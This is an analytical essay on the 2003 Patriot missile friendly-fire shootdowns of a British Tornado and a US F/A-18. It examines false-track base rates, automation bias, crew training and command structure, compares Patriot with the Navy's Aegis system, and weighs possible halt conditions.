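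Even the figure of eleven is uncertain. *Machine Failing* counts 12 engagements, three of them (25 percent) friendly fire. Its count appears to include an F-16's attack on a Patriot battery, although the battery did not fire. Adding the reported launch at a false track on 22 March to the official eleven would also give three mistakes in 12. One briefing to the Defense Science Board was titled "Overview of Patriot Volleys 2-15", which suggests that batteries fired at least 15 volleys. Some of these may have been repeat shots at the same missile, so the title does not prove that there were more mistakes.

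These rates describe launches, but before launching, the crew needed to know how likely a missile symbol was to represent a real missile. That depends on the number of false missile tracks. No exact count is public, though Military.com's summary of Riggs's reporting mentions hundreds. If there were 200, which is purely an assumption, and the nine engaged missiles were the only real ones, about 4 percent of missile tracks (9 of 209) would have been real.

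Nine is probably too low a count of real missile tracks, because a radar can also show a missile that threatens no defended area. *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* reports an analysis by Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, who found 23 Iraqi launches in the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command's report. She subtracted the nine reported intercepts, one missile that blew itself up and four that were out of Patriot's range, and thought Patriot should have intercepted the remaining nine. The Defense Science Board, by contrast, found that batteries had engaged every missile that threatened an area assigned to Patriot. The disagreement may be about which areas Patriot was supposed to defend. If all 23 launches appeared on Patriot screens, 23 of 223 missile tracks were real, or about 10 percent.

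The result depends heavily on the assumed number of false tracks. With nine real missiles, 31 percent of tracks would be real if there were 20 false ones, but less than 2 percent would be if there were 500. The reported hundreds also include false tracks from before the invasion, and several batteries may have reported the same false track. The calculation therefore shows only that a missile symbol on its own could have been weak evidence of a real missile.

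Crews usually had more information than the symbol alone. Many false tracks disappeared quickly, and the one on Echo's screen on 2 April reportedly looked unlike any the crew had seen. They had reason to put the chance of a real missile above 4 percent, but when so few tracks are real, only a very accurate test can show that a track is probably a missile. If a test passed all nine real missiles and rejected 95 percent of the 200 false tracks, ten false tracks would still pass, so a track that passed would be slightly more likely to be false than real. For 90 percent of the tracks that passed to be real, the test would have to reject 199 of the 200 false ones.

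Firing can be justified even when the probability of a real missile is low. Bertuccelli estimates that failing to launch at a real missile could kill thousands of people, while a mistaken launch at a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If a missile would kill 1,000 people, a 4 percent chance of one means 40 expected deaths, which would justify firing if the crew's only choices were to fire or hold fire. But 1,000 deaths assumes something like a chemical warhead hitting a crowded target. If the missile would kill ten people, the expected loss falls to 0.4 deaths, and the possible loss of an aircraft matters much more. In either case, a quick check that could rule out a false track is valuable if there is time.

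None of these percentages applies to the Tornado, which Patriot had classified as an anti-radiation missile. No public source gives the number of false anti-radiation missile symbols. Iraq reportedly fired no such missiles at coalition ground systems, so every one of these symbols was presumably wrong, though the crew could not have known that at the time.

### Why nothing registered the mismatch

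Patriot's classification criteria tested whether an object could be a missile, but published accounts do not suggest that they accounted for how common missiles were. According to The Cove's article, the system analyzed an object's speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, and whether it was flying in a pair. (If the system did check for pairs, flying in one should have counted against an object being a missile.) The list does not include the number of friendly aircraft in the area or the number of earlier missile tracks that had turned out to be false. As far as is publicly known, the same flight profile would have produced the same symbol whether the sky was empty or as crowded as it was over Kuwait.

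The settings were one way to use local knowledge, but the Army had not matched the limits for anti-radiation missiles to the weapons Iraq was thought to have. Tighter limits could have excluded flight profiles that no Iraqi missile would follow, but not a false track or an aircraft whose profile matched that of a missile still within the limits.

The Army already had evidence that the computer could misclassify objects. Hawley's 2007 review says that a series of operational tests revealed the problem and that later software upgrades did not fully fix it. *Machine Failing*, citing Paul Scharre, adds that testers had identified the risk that Patriot would mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. According to Hawley, the Army assumed that operators would compensate for these errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

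To compensate, an operator had to tell a doubtful classification from a sound one. Citing an Army manual, Bertuccelli describes a color scheme of green for friendly, amber for unknown and red for hostile. The colors did not show how close a track was to the boundary between two categories, so an object that barely met the limits for a missile looked the same as one that met them easily.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, illustrate the weakness of this kind of display with a light that is green when a measurement is above 50 percent and red otherwise. Near 50 percent, a tiny change in the measurement changes the light's color. The paper is about decision aids in general and does not discuss Patriot, but something similar may have happened when the second F/A-18 suddenly changed from an unknown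 object to a ballistic missile on Alpha Battery's screen, because a small change in the jet's measured flight could have pushed it over a limit. Interference is another possible explanation.

Larwood and colleagues also distinguish between telling operators how confident a system is in a particular output and warning them that conditions are near or beyond the limits of its design. They suggest such a warning as a safeguard, but note that these limits can be hard to detect and that checking whether engineers have defined them correctly is an unsolved research problem.

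No public source describes either kind of information on Patriot's displays in 2003. A few features came close:

- The "unknown" category acknowledged that the system could not identify a track, but a track with a missile symbol had already left that category.
- The sign on Echo's screen that several batteries were tracking the supposed missile could easily look like a measure of confidence, but it only counted batteries.
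- Bertuccelli mentions an "impact ellipse" that crews used to verify a missile's expected landing point. An ellipse can show uncertainty about where a missile will land, but it takes for granted that the object is a missile.
- Operators could call up a track's speed and flight history, which gave them evidence to judge for themselves but no estimate of how reliable the classification was.

Hawley reviewed about 20 years of test reports and human-factors assessments, many of them about controls, displays and symbols. He doesn't mention a confidence indicator in his published account. This is some evidence that Patriot didn't have one, since it would have been relevant to his argument that crews trusted the computer too much. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the classification software is secret and the computer might have calculated a confidence score without displaying it.

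Hawley explains how such a gap can arise in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Designers automate every function they can and leave the operators to override the system when its engagement logic is wrong. The operators are then responsible for detecting the computer's mistakes, but they may not have the information to do so.

### Six cues and what happened to them

There was some evidence against the classifications, and more could have been obtained. The table shows whether anyone measured each cue, whether the crew could see it, and whether a known rule covered how to respond. The Tornado entries rely mainly on the Ministry of Defence. Most of the F/A-18 entries come from Riggs, CNA, and Raytheon's arguments in court.

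| Cue | Measured | Shown to the crew | Tied to a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFF silence | Yes for the Tornado. No public record of a query to the F/A-18 | Yes for the Tornado, as an unanswered query | Yes, but silence counted as a trait of a missile |
| Flight path over time | Yes, by the radar | Current symbol on the screen; history on request | Could change the classification, but no known rule required the crew to wait |
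| Speed | Yes, by the radar | On a separate page, one tab away | Reportedly, for the F/A-18: special instructions called for a check, but automatic mode did not wait for it |
| Other sensors | Yes. An E-3 tracked the F/A-18 as friendly; other batteries saw no missile near the Tornado | By radio for the Tornado. For the F/A-18, Patriot did not match its tracks with the E-3's | No known rule required another sensor to agree |
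| Record of false tracks | Yes, in at least one battalion's daily reports | Not on the screen; soldiers relied on memory and word of mouth | None known |
| Isolation | The Tornado battery's crew knew it had no direct data link | No on-screen warning described | No known extra check. Echo gained authority to fire when it lost contact on 3 April |

The radar collected data on speed and flight path, two of the strongest cues. The main problem, more than any lack of sensors, was that someone had to decide to look at the data, or wait for more of it, while the symbol put the crew under pressure to act quickly.

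When a rule did account for weak evidence, it sometimes made a launch more likely. The Tornado's dead transponder helped it meet the criteria for a missile. When Echo lost contact with its command center, it no longer needed outside approval to fire, although its crew chose not to. Both rules make sense in a heavy missile attack, because missiles do not answer IFF queries and an enemy could destroy a battery while it waited for permission over a broken link. In Iraq, however, equipment failures and friendly aircraft were much more common than missiles.

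Unlike the other cues, the record of false tracks did not concern one particular object. No single false track proved that Patriot was outside its tested conditions, but a count could have suggested it, since dozens of missile symbols without an impact or a satellite launch report would be hard to explain if the system was working as intended. Someone could have made the count without a new sensor by comparing the daily reports with confirmed launches, then sent the result back to the crews.

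### Whether the aircraft were outside what Patriot was built to handle

Some recent writers treat the shootdowns as early examples of a problem that now affects machine learning, in which a system performs badly on inputs unlike those its developers used. Brookings makes this connection by quoting Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), who said that battlefields vary more than the limited data engineers use to build and verify autonomous systems. UNIDIR (2021) similarly stated, when announcing his report, that these systems need data that match the data used to develop and test them.

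The AI Incident Database's *Incident 444* lists the loss of the Tornado under "lack of capability or robustness". The label is weak evidence because a computer assigned it and the entry wrongly names the US Air Force as Patriot's operator.

In 2003, Patriot used limits set by programmers as its criteria, and there was no known set of training examples with which to compare the Tornado or the F/A-18. The closest equivalent to that comparison is to ask whether the designers had allowed for the signals and objects that the system encountered.

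The false tracks fit the description well. The computer was building tracks from signals it should have rejected, whether the interference came from other Patriot radars, as Postol proposed, or from somewhere else. The general problem had been known since 1991, but the software evidently could not handle this form of it.

Detecting such an input would still have been difficult. By the time a false track reached the classification step, it could have had a missile's speed, altitude and path, so a warning system that examined only the finished track would have found nothing strange about it. The system would have had to examine the original signals, or the number of earlier tracks that had turned out to be false.

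The Tornado does not fit the description in the same way, because it met all of Patriot's broad criteria for a missile. A jet descending to its base at the published speed and height is also routine near an airfield. Hawley's 2007 review connects the shootdowns with "atypical or off-nominal situations", but that phrase suits the Tornado's dead transponder better than its flight path. Tests had reportedly revealed the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, so the fault was known but remained in the system.

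A warning about unfamiliar inputs would probably not have saved the Tornado, because its track was within the programmed limits. A confidence score that measured only how well the track fitted those limits would probably not have helped either. A useful score would also have had to include how well the track fitted a landing jet and how much more common jets were than missiles.

An invented test shows why the numbers of each matter. Suppose engineers present a classifier with 100 missiles and 100 aircraft. It recognizes every missile and mistakes one aircraft for a missile, so 100 of its 101 missile symbols are correct, or 99 percent. They then use the same classifier in a war with 4,000 aircraft for every missile. It still mistakes only one aircraft in 100, but now produces 40 false missile symbols for each real one, and only about 2 percent of its missile symbols are correct. Every aircraft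 in the war could be of a type that the engineers had tested. (The error rate is far higher than the number of wrong engagements in Iraq would suggest.)

Larwood and colleagues recommend comparing a system's accuracy on its development data with its accuracy in the environment where people will use it. For Patriot, that would have meant testing the software with realistic numbers of friendly aircraft, including some that did not answer IFF queries. Hawley does not say in his account of the test reports whether anyone did this before 2003.

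The battery that shot down the Tornado had no direct link to its command center and no Mode 1 codes, so it was in a more unusual state than the aircraft. From a warning about the battery's condition, the crew could have learned that a missing IFF reply was weaker evidence than usual that an aircraft was hostile.

The F/A-18 could belong in either group. If the missile symbol was a false track, as Hawley believes, the cause was a type of signal that the software could not handle. If it was the jet's own track, as Central Command's summary indicates, the problem may have been closer to the Tornado's, in that an ordinary aircraft could meet the criteria for a missile. The Army's finding of an "electromagnetic anomaly" supports the first explanation, but interference could also have distorted measurements of the real jet enough to make it resemble a missile.

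## What the crews were trained to question and whether they could have intervened

Patriot's computer misclassified both aircraft, which left a few soldiers at consoles to catch the mistakes. Hawley describes their job as supervisory control, in which the computer runs the engagement while a human sets its goals, watches it and interrupts if something goes wrong. This is also called being "on the loop". An operator "in the loop", such as a Patriot operator in semi-automatic mode, makes the main decisions with the computer's help.

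Supervising a system can be harder than operating it. According to Hawley, a supervisor has less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to monitor, and long stretches without trouble encourage people to skip checks. Someone who has only been watching notices an unusual event later and takes longer to act than an operator would. Supervisors also need to know how the computer reaches its conclusions, or they can't tell when one is wrong.

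### A minute to decide

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, asked in a 2004 email how to "establish vigilance at the proper time" in a job that consisted of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In 30 days of war, up to 40 American batteries made eleven official engagements, or about one for every four batteries. Most crews probably never fired, so they had no real engagement to learn from.

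The soldiers' actions in both shootdowns suggest that they were paying attention and believed what they saw. The crew that shot down the Tornado noticed the symbol, sent an IFF query and reportedly radioed other units. Echo Battery, which fired at the F/A-18, was on high alert and watching the supposed missile approach. This evidence makes boredom a poor explanation for the shootdowns. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defense systems, nevertheless names a lack of vigilance, caused by having too little to do, as a key factor in them.

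This is closer to automation bias, which Hawley defines as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong direction. Both shootdowns were errors of commission, and a more alert crew with the same beliefs might have fired sooner.

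The RAF Board found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado, but Hawley gives less than ten seconds. He may have been counting only the last step before the launch. The longer figure fits better with the account in *Army of None*, since the lieutenant could hardly have sent an IFF query, radioed other units and heard back from them in ten seconds. A minute was also long enough for the crew to check the track's speed, if they had seen a reason to.

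### React quickly, engage early, trust the system

The Army had given crews little reason to look for signs that the system was wrong. Hawley writes that Patriot's culture emphasized "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", which he attributes to the system's apparent success against Scuds in 1991. The RAF Board found that the Tornado battery's crew had learned the same three habits.

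These habits suit an attack by real missiles, but together they left a crew few chances to discover a mistake. A crew that had learned them was unlikely to wait for the track to change or to open the page showing the data behind the symbol.

The Army's board of inquiry criticized training that emphasized "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". According to Hawley, units practiced air battles much as they practiced setting up the equipment, and evaluators checked whether crews had completed the routine. A crew could therefore pass by performing the steps well and come to believe it was ready for combat. The board concluded that Patriot was "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

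The Army also found that operators had watched only for ballistic missiles and that its simulators could not present false tracks, so crews could not use them to practice judging whether a missile was real. According to McCarthy's summary, the RAF Board found that the Tornado battery's crew had trained to recognize generic threats rather than those in Iraq, and had no training in identifying false alarms. Even if the crew had looked up the Tornado's speed, it might not have known whether an Iraqi missile could fly that slowly.

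Operational tests had revealed the misclassification problem, but Hawley reports that this information did not reach operator training, tactics or unit procedures. Users continued to believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles, so the crews did not know to question its classifications.

Hawley's review of test reports suggests that the warnings were not acted on partly because evaluators often dismissed operators' difficulties as isolated training issues that the Army could fix later. The Army usually didn't fix them. He also writes that a program's managers must produce a plan to correct any equipment fault found in a test, whereas the commands responsible for training don't have to respond when evaluators tell them it is poor.

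Inexperience made it harder for crews to compensate. According to Hawley, after 1991 the Army used less experienced operating crews and gave them less training. It tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in the control stations and command centers. The officer who decided to fire at the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training, according to *Army of None*, as quoted by Bode and Watts.

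More years with Patriot would not necessarily have helped, because an officer who had spent them on routine drills with a system that seemed to work might have trusted it even more. Hawley recommends practice with "tough cases" so that operators learn when to trust the computer. He does not want them to distrust it all the time, because a crew that kept interfering could be overwhelmed in a large missile attack.

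### Hawley's 1992 paper and the 2004 inquiry

Hawley had described many of these problems in 1992, while working on a command-and-control project for the air defense community at Fort Bliss. His paper, "The Human Side of Automation", summarized research on how people work with automated systems and applied it to air defense. He wrote it to support his unsuccessful warnings about automatic mode.

After the shootdowns, Hawley gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A warrant officer on the investigating team later told Hawley that it "predicted everything that happened to Patriot during OIF" (Operation Iraqi Freedom). This praise comes from Hawley's own account, and the Army Research Laboratory did not publish a version of the paper until 2005, so outsiders cannot easily check what the 1992 text predicted. Hawley makes a more modest claim for his field, that specialists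 can predict the kinds of errors people will make with a system, but not when or how often.

Vane's email led to an Army Research Laboratory inquiry, which Hawley headed. In the summer and fall of 2004, his team read documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and watched Patriot crews train. Vane wanted to know how the air defense branch had got into a position where the two engagements could happen, not to have them reconstructed again.

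The team's explanation began with the designers, who had left operators to handle whatever the computer could not, without checking whether people could do it. Hawley calls this "undisciplined automation." The Army then put too much faith in the technology, failed to deal with its known errors, drilled crews in routines and gave important jobs to inexperienced soldiers. By the time the war began, automation bias was likely. Hawley warned against blaming the operators too much, because other people had made the decisions behind these problems years earlier.

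The explanation is plausible, but the team based it on two known failures. A stronger test would compare the crews that fired with crews that saw a wrong symbol and held fire. Riggs describes two such cases, Alpha Battery after White's death and Echo Battery the next day. Both crews had presumably received much the same training as those that fired. Alpha had more time, and Echo had good reason by then to doubt its screen. Poor training made a mistake more likely, but these two crews still questioned the computer.

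### Where a crew could intervene

A crew could influence an automatic engagement at only a few points, which Hawley calls "decision leverage points". Switching to semi-automatic mode or keeping the launchers on standby could delay the defense against real missiles as well as the doubtful one, and a hold-fire order was useful only once an interceptor was in flight.

A more useful control would have let a crew delay firing on one suspicious track while the computer could still engage the others. Crews could set a track's identity by hand, but it is not publicly known whether marking a supposed ballistic missile as friendly would have stopped an automatic launch.

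Bode and Watts argue that automatic mode reduced the operator to someone with a veto and only seconds to use it. They call the role "minimal" but "impossibly complex", since the operator has little to do until the moment when the computer is wrong, and must then understand both the computer and the air battle well enough to overrule it. For human control to be meaningful, they propose three conditions besides the ability to abort an attack:

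- The operator understands how the system selects targets and where it is weak. The Army had not taught Patriot crews about the known classification errors.
- The operator understands the situation. The Tornado battery could not see the wider airspace, and Patriot had not matched its tracks of the two F/A-18s with those of the E-3 early warning aircraft.
- The operator is able to examine the system's conclusion instead of simply trusting it. The Tornado crew had perhaps a minute for this, while Echo's crew believed it had seconds.

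By this standard, neither crew had meaningful control. Bode and Watts also argue that the way militaries operate air defenses has made human control meaningless in some situations, and that states have come to accept this. Alpha's officers, however, examined the data and waited despite an order to launch, which suggests that crews using the same equipment can have real control when they have time and are willing to doubt the symbol.

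Requiring a human to authorize each launch would not have been enough. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a human confirmed the engagement. This conflicts with Hawley's account of the F/A-18, in which the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Their description could fit the Tornado, since the British account describes the crew launching the interceptor. If so, a person approved that launch without correcting the computer's mistake. Hawley similarly writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

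Patriot was also supposed to operate under "positive human control". Hawley complains that nobody clearly defined this requirement, and that officials considered it met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station".

### The dispute over the reprimand

An Army board of inquiry nevertheless recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director in the F/A-18 case. According to Hawley, the board found there had been enough evidence to terminate the engagement after the interceptors launched. He considers the reprimand unwarranted and the board's reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how easy an outcome was to foresee once it is known.

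Hawley defends the crews in both shootdowns, arguing that they did what the Army had trained them to do. That is a good reason for leniency, but it does not show that the board was wrong about the evidence. There may have been enough information to stop the engagement but little chance that someone with that training would use it in time.

The timing supports Hawley's position. The soldiers had at most about ten seconds to stop the interceptors, and by his account the tactical director had not expected a launch. The board's reasoning is classified, so it is unclear which evidence the board thought should have been decisive in that time.

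The published account of the reprimand concerns the failure to stop the interceptors after launch, when intervening was hardest. A criticism of what happened before launch would be stronger, because the E-3 had reported both jets as friendly and operators could have seen the track's speed by switching one tab.

Central Command took no disciplinary action over the F/A-18 shootdown, although NBC News reported that the command's summary found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The summary gave too little detail to show how serious the violation was. Raytheon claimed in court that the tactical director had skipped a required check of the track data. This may be the same violation, but no source connects the two.

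A breach of launch procedure does not necessarily conflict with the decision against punishment, because it may have been minor or common practice among units. It does complicate Hawley's defense that the soldiers were doing as they had been told, unless their training had taught them to ignore the procedure.

### McCarthy's analysis of the command structure

McCarthy avoids assigning blame in his analysis of the Tornado shootdown. He uses a method that his thesis supervisor, the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, developed for complex systems. The method treats safety as a problem of control and feedback, in which each level of an organization must set limits on the level below and check whether they work. An accident can happen without any component breaking if people act on a mistaken picture of the system. McCarthy looked for such failures at seven levels.

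| Level | Missing control or feedback | Mistaken belief, where McCarthy suggests one |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado crew | No warning that the IFF had failed | The IFF was working |
| Patriot battery | No data link or Mode 1 codes; overly broad missile criteria | The target was a missile, and Mode 4 was enough to identify friendly aircraft |
| Patriot battalion headquarters | No instructions by radio to narrow the criteria; too little training in identifying targets | Possibly that IFF made it safe for the battery to operate alone |
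| RAF air wing | No check of every IFF mode before takeoff, and no check of replies in flight | The Mode 4 ground test was enough, and the crew would hear of any later fault |
| Land command | No full air picture for the batteries | None given |
| Air command | Approach procedures that ignored the batteries' positions | None given |
| Combined headquarters | Incomplete policies on IFF checks, missile criteria and aircraft flying near batteries | Ground checks of IFF were enough |

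The battery depended on the Tornado's Mode 4, the air wing on a test before the engines started, and the airmen on a warning that did not work, but nobody was monitoring these safeguards. McCarthy therefore recommends querying aircraft whenever they pass from one controller to another and telling the crew if their aircraft does not reply. He also wants someone independent to check the codes, because an aircraft loaded with the wrong codes will pass if the ground crew uses the same codes for the test.

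He recommends training Patriot crews to classify targets without relying on the computer, so that they can recognize its mistakes and override them. This would address the weakness that the Army's own board found. Crews would also need information besides the symbol, so his recommendations on communications matter as much as the one on training.

The main weakness of the analysis is its evidence. McCarthy's facts about the shootdown come from summaries by the Ministry of Defence and the Defense Science Board, so his explanations of what commanders believed are often inferences. His diagram also stops at the wartime headquarters, leaving out the contractor, the testers and the school at Fort Bliss. He lists inadequate training as a failure of the battalion, but Hawley, who had access to the Army's investigation, traced the training problem much further back.

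### The Navy's approach with Aegis

If Patriot crews trusted the computer because the Army had taught them to, another organization might have used a similar system more safely. Kahn and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compare Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's shipboard air defense system. Both can identify targets automatically, recommend which to engage, and fire unless a human stops them.

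The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode and stressed how little time a user has to decide about a ballistic missile. The Navy preferred to leave decisions to people. Several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is operating automatically. A 1991 Navy training manual warned them that the IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to get as many air units as possible to the contact.

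That advice could have helped the Tornado, which was silent because of such a fault. But the same manual required sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get a correct IFF reply. Under pressure, a Navy crew might have reached the same conclusion as the Patriot crew.

The Navy's approach had also failed in the opposite way. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a failure to trust accurate information from the machine, because the ship's Aegis system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing while the crew reported a military aircraft descending.

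There are other explanations for the Vincennes shootdown. Bode and Watts note that this was the first combat deployment of an Aegis cruiser, that several senior people in its combat center were uncomfortable with the computerized system, and that the Pentagon named stress as a likely factor. The Navy later changed the displays to remove obvious sources of error. *Machine Failing* treats the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns as examples of flawed software development and procurement. If that is right, the contrast between an Army that trusted machines too much and a Navy that trusted them too little is less important than it looks.

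Aegis and Patriot also differ in design. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis crews can separately turn on rules for sending IFF queries, assigning identities and removing tracks that are probably clutter. Patriot's automatic identification mode combines more of these functions in one setting. Aegis may therefore offer more of the leverage points that Hawley found lacking in Patriot, and any advantage it has could come from its design as well as from the Navy's training. Kahn and colleagues do not compare rates of mistaken engagements, so their study cannot show which service's approach is safer.

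Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper that discusses both systems, puts more weight on design. It argues that brittleness and opacity are "upstream design problems, not operator problems", and that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a military fields a system. The Patriot case partly supports this, because commanders in Kuwait could not have given crews a better display. But they changed the launchers' status within days of the Tornado's loss, and they could also have told crews about the known classification errors.

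The Navy's preference for human decisions offered little protection against automation bias in a more recent shootdown, because the sailors did not know that their information was unreliable. The cruiser USS Gettysburg, which carries Aegis, fired on Navy jets over the Red Sea, and the Navy lost an F/A-18. The Navy released its findings on the friendly-fire incident in December 2025, as reported in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the sailors on watch did not clearly understand which identification functions were working, and crews relied on displays that were less accurate than they assumed.

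## Whether a halt condition would have prevented the launches

A halt condition would have been worth having in Iraq only if it had stopped the launch at the Tornado or the F/A-18 without letting through any of the nine Iraqi missiles that Patriot engaged.

No public source describes a replay of either engagement with a halt condition in force, so any conclusion about its effect is an inference. The only partial exception is the RAF Board's finding that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had delayed firing.

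### How long a launch could wait

Published timelines for Iraq's missiles allow roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage a FROG-7 rocket and put an Al Samoud's flight time at three or four minutes. Only part of that time is available for a check, because the radar must first find the missile and the interceptor must then reach it.

The crew can use some of the time for checks without delaying the intercept, though. Suppose that the missile and interceptor both average 1,000 meters per second, about three times the speed of sound, and that the interceptor can reach 20 km. It should then launch when the missile is 40 km away. The crew has 60 seconds for checks before then if the radar detects the missile at 100 km, but only five seconds if it detects it at 45 km.

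After that, each second of delay brings the point where the interceptor meets the missile 500 meters closer to the battery. On 27 March 2003 a Patriot intercepted an Iraqi missile 2.7 km from the coalition's land headquarters, which the Ministry of Defence places at Camp Doha. If the battery stood next to the headquarters and the speeds were as assumed, five or six more seconds of delay would have reduced that distance to zero. This estimate is rough, since the battery may have stood elsewhere or had an earlier chance to fire.

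A late intercept may also fail to protect the people below, even if it hits. Commanders feared missiles with chemical warheads, and one that breaks up low over a camp may still spread its contents on the people there. A halt therefore has to end well before the last moment when an interceptor could hit.

The danger was real for the battery that shot down the Tornado. McCarthy thinks it was protecting the troops at Camp Doha, and five days after the shootdown a missile came close to the headquarters there.

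### Five rules and what they would have done

The table applies five possible halt conditions to the two shootdowns and the nine real missiles. The entries in the last three columns are inferences, although the RAF Board's finding supports the first entry for the Tornado.

| Halt condition | Was the input available in 2003? | Tornado | F/A-18 | Nine real missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a longer stretch of flight path | Yes, from the battery's own radar | Triggers; probably prevents the launch | Triggers; probably prevents it if the wait is long enough | Delays every launch, unless the wait fits into free time |
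| Check the speed | Yes, one tab away | Doubtful, because some anti-radiation missiles may be as slow as a jet | Prevents the launch if the symbol was the jet's own track; doubtful if it was a false track | Lets them pass after a few seconds |
| Require a launch report from another sensor | In the theater, but not reliably at the battery | Prevents the launch, but might block fire at a real anti-radiation missile too | Very probably prevents the launch | Lets them pass only if the report arrives in time |
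| Block self-defense fire when the battery is isolated or lacks IFF codes | Yes, before any track appeared | Triggers and prevents the launch | Probably does not trigger | No effect |
| Require a second look after a set number of false tracks | Scattered among reports | Might trigger; result depends on the look | Triggers; result depends on the look | Delays every launch once the number is reached |

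The length of the wait needed depends on what the radar was tracking. Ignoring air resistance, a ballistic missile whose engine has stopped gains almost 10 meters per second of downward speed every second. After five seconds it is about 120 meters below the straight line it would have followed without gravity, and after ten seconds about 490 meters. A jet in level flight or a steady descent keeps to a straight line. If the radar could measure height to within a few tens of meters, five to ten seconds might have been enough to tell White's jet from a ballistic missile.

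A false track is a harder case, but even the kind that Postol proposed might not fall as a missile does. For example, a false object might appear 15 km beyond a jet that is flying away from the radar at 250 meters per second and an altitude of 9 km. During the 25 seconds the jet takes to go from 4 km to about 10 km away along the ground, the false object descends at an average of 156 meters per second in the first half and 149 in the second. A freely falling missile would descend about 120 meters per second faster in the second half than in the first. Postol compared altitude, speed and rate of descent, and a false object can resemble a missile on all three without accelerating downward as a missile would.

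The test would be weaker low in the atmosphere, where air resistance slows a real missile. Patriot's software may also have already included a similar test, but the criteria are secret.

Echo Battery believed it had only seconds, so a ten-second wait would have looked suicidal to its crew. But another battery had reported the supposed missile before Echo did. If the wait had started with that first report, part of it would have passed by the time Echo saw the symbol. The rule would also have needed to define what a battery does when the wait ends. Firing automatically after ten seconds would be safe only if the computer had corrected the symbol by then, and no public source gives the time either correction would have taken.

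The computer had presumably checked speed already, since speed was reportedly among the traits it used to classify a track. Repeating the check with the same limits would have changed nothing. A second check is useful only if it applies a narrower limit or if a person compares the track's speed with what is known about the enemy's missiles.

For ballistic missiles, a narrower limit looks feasible. A missile launched at 45 degrees towards a target at distance R is slowest at the top of its arc, where, ignoring air resistance, its speed is

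√(gR/2)

with g the acceleration due to gravity. That gives 700 meters per second for a target 100 km away and about 500 for one 50 km away. A limit of 350 meters per second would be well above the speed of a returning jet and would still admit any missile fired this way from more than 25 km. Steeper launches and air resistance would reduce the margin, and the Defense Science Board did call the Iraqi missiles "relatively slow".

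The Army's written procedures reportedly included a speed check on 2 April, but in automatic mode the system could fire before anyone had done it. A halt condition would have had to stop the launchers from firing until someone had confirmed the speed.

**Launch report.** A rule requiring outside evidence of an enemy missile launch would have had the best chance of preventing both shootdowns, because no enemy missile had been launched in either case. It would also have prevented the Patriot launch at a false track on 22 March. If the rule had failed in the F/A-18 case, the most likely cause would have been a false satellite alarm. Exploding bombs had registered as launches in 1991, and there was heavy fighting around Karbala.

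Getting the report to the battery would have been difficult. Other sensors observed at least eight of the nine real engagements well enough for the Defense Science Board to declare them successes, so much of the evidence existed. But the Board found that the communication links and the ability to match tracks from different sensors were "simply not there". An analyst can combine recordings weeks later, but a crew facing a FROG-7 would have needed the answer in well under 90 seconds.

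The failure rates used here are invented to illustrate how reliable the reports would have had to be. If one report in ten failed to arrive in time, the rule would have had a 61 percent chance of stopping fire on at least one of the nine missiles, and would have let 0.9 missiles through on average. The rule would have saved three airmen, so counting only deaths, it would have been worth having if each missile that got through killed fewer than 3.3 people on average. If only one report in a hundred failed, that threshold would rise to 33. A chemical warhead landing on a crowded camp could kill more than 33 people.

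Anti-radiation missiles need a different rule, because a satellite that can detect a ballistic missile launch may not detect a small missile leaving an aircraft. The equivalent evidence would be a report of an enemy aircraft in a position to fire. There was probably no such report on 22 March, but the isolated battery could not have received one quickly if there had been.

The battery that shot down the Tornado had neither a direct link to its battalion nor Mode 1 codes, so a rule blocking self-defense fire by a battery isolated in this way would have applied all night. However, the crew could reach the battalion through a neighboring battery's radio. If that relay counted as a link, only the missing codes would have triggered the rule.

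Unlike the other conditions, this one can be cleared by a crew before an engagement begins. Commanders who knew that the battery could not defend itself would have had a strong reason to move it, get the codes to it or tell pilots to avoid it. The condition would not have saved White, because Echo was in contact with its command center, which ordered the launchers to ready, and the system was engaging a supposed ballistic missile. A rule limited to anti-radiation missiles would not have delayed fire at any of the nine real ballistic missiles.

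The objection to a halt condition is that a radar crew under a real anti-radiation attack cannot wait. At twice the speed of sound, a missile covers 40 km in about a minute, roughly the time the Tornado's battery had to decide. If the crew lost the radar, the troops would lose their protection from ballistic missiles. Switching off the radar would remove the signal the missile homes on, but it would also remove that protection, and some missiles can continue towards the radar's last known position.

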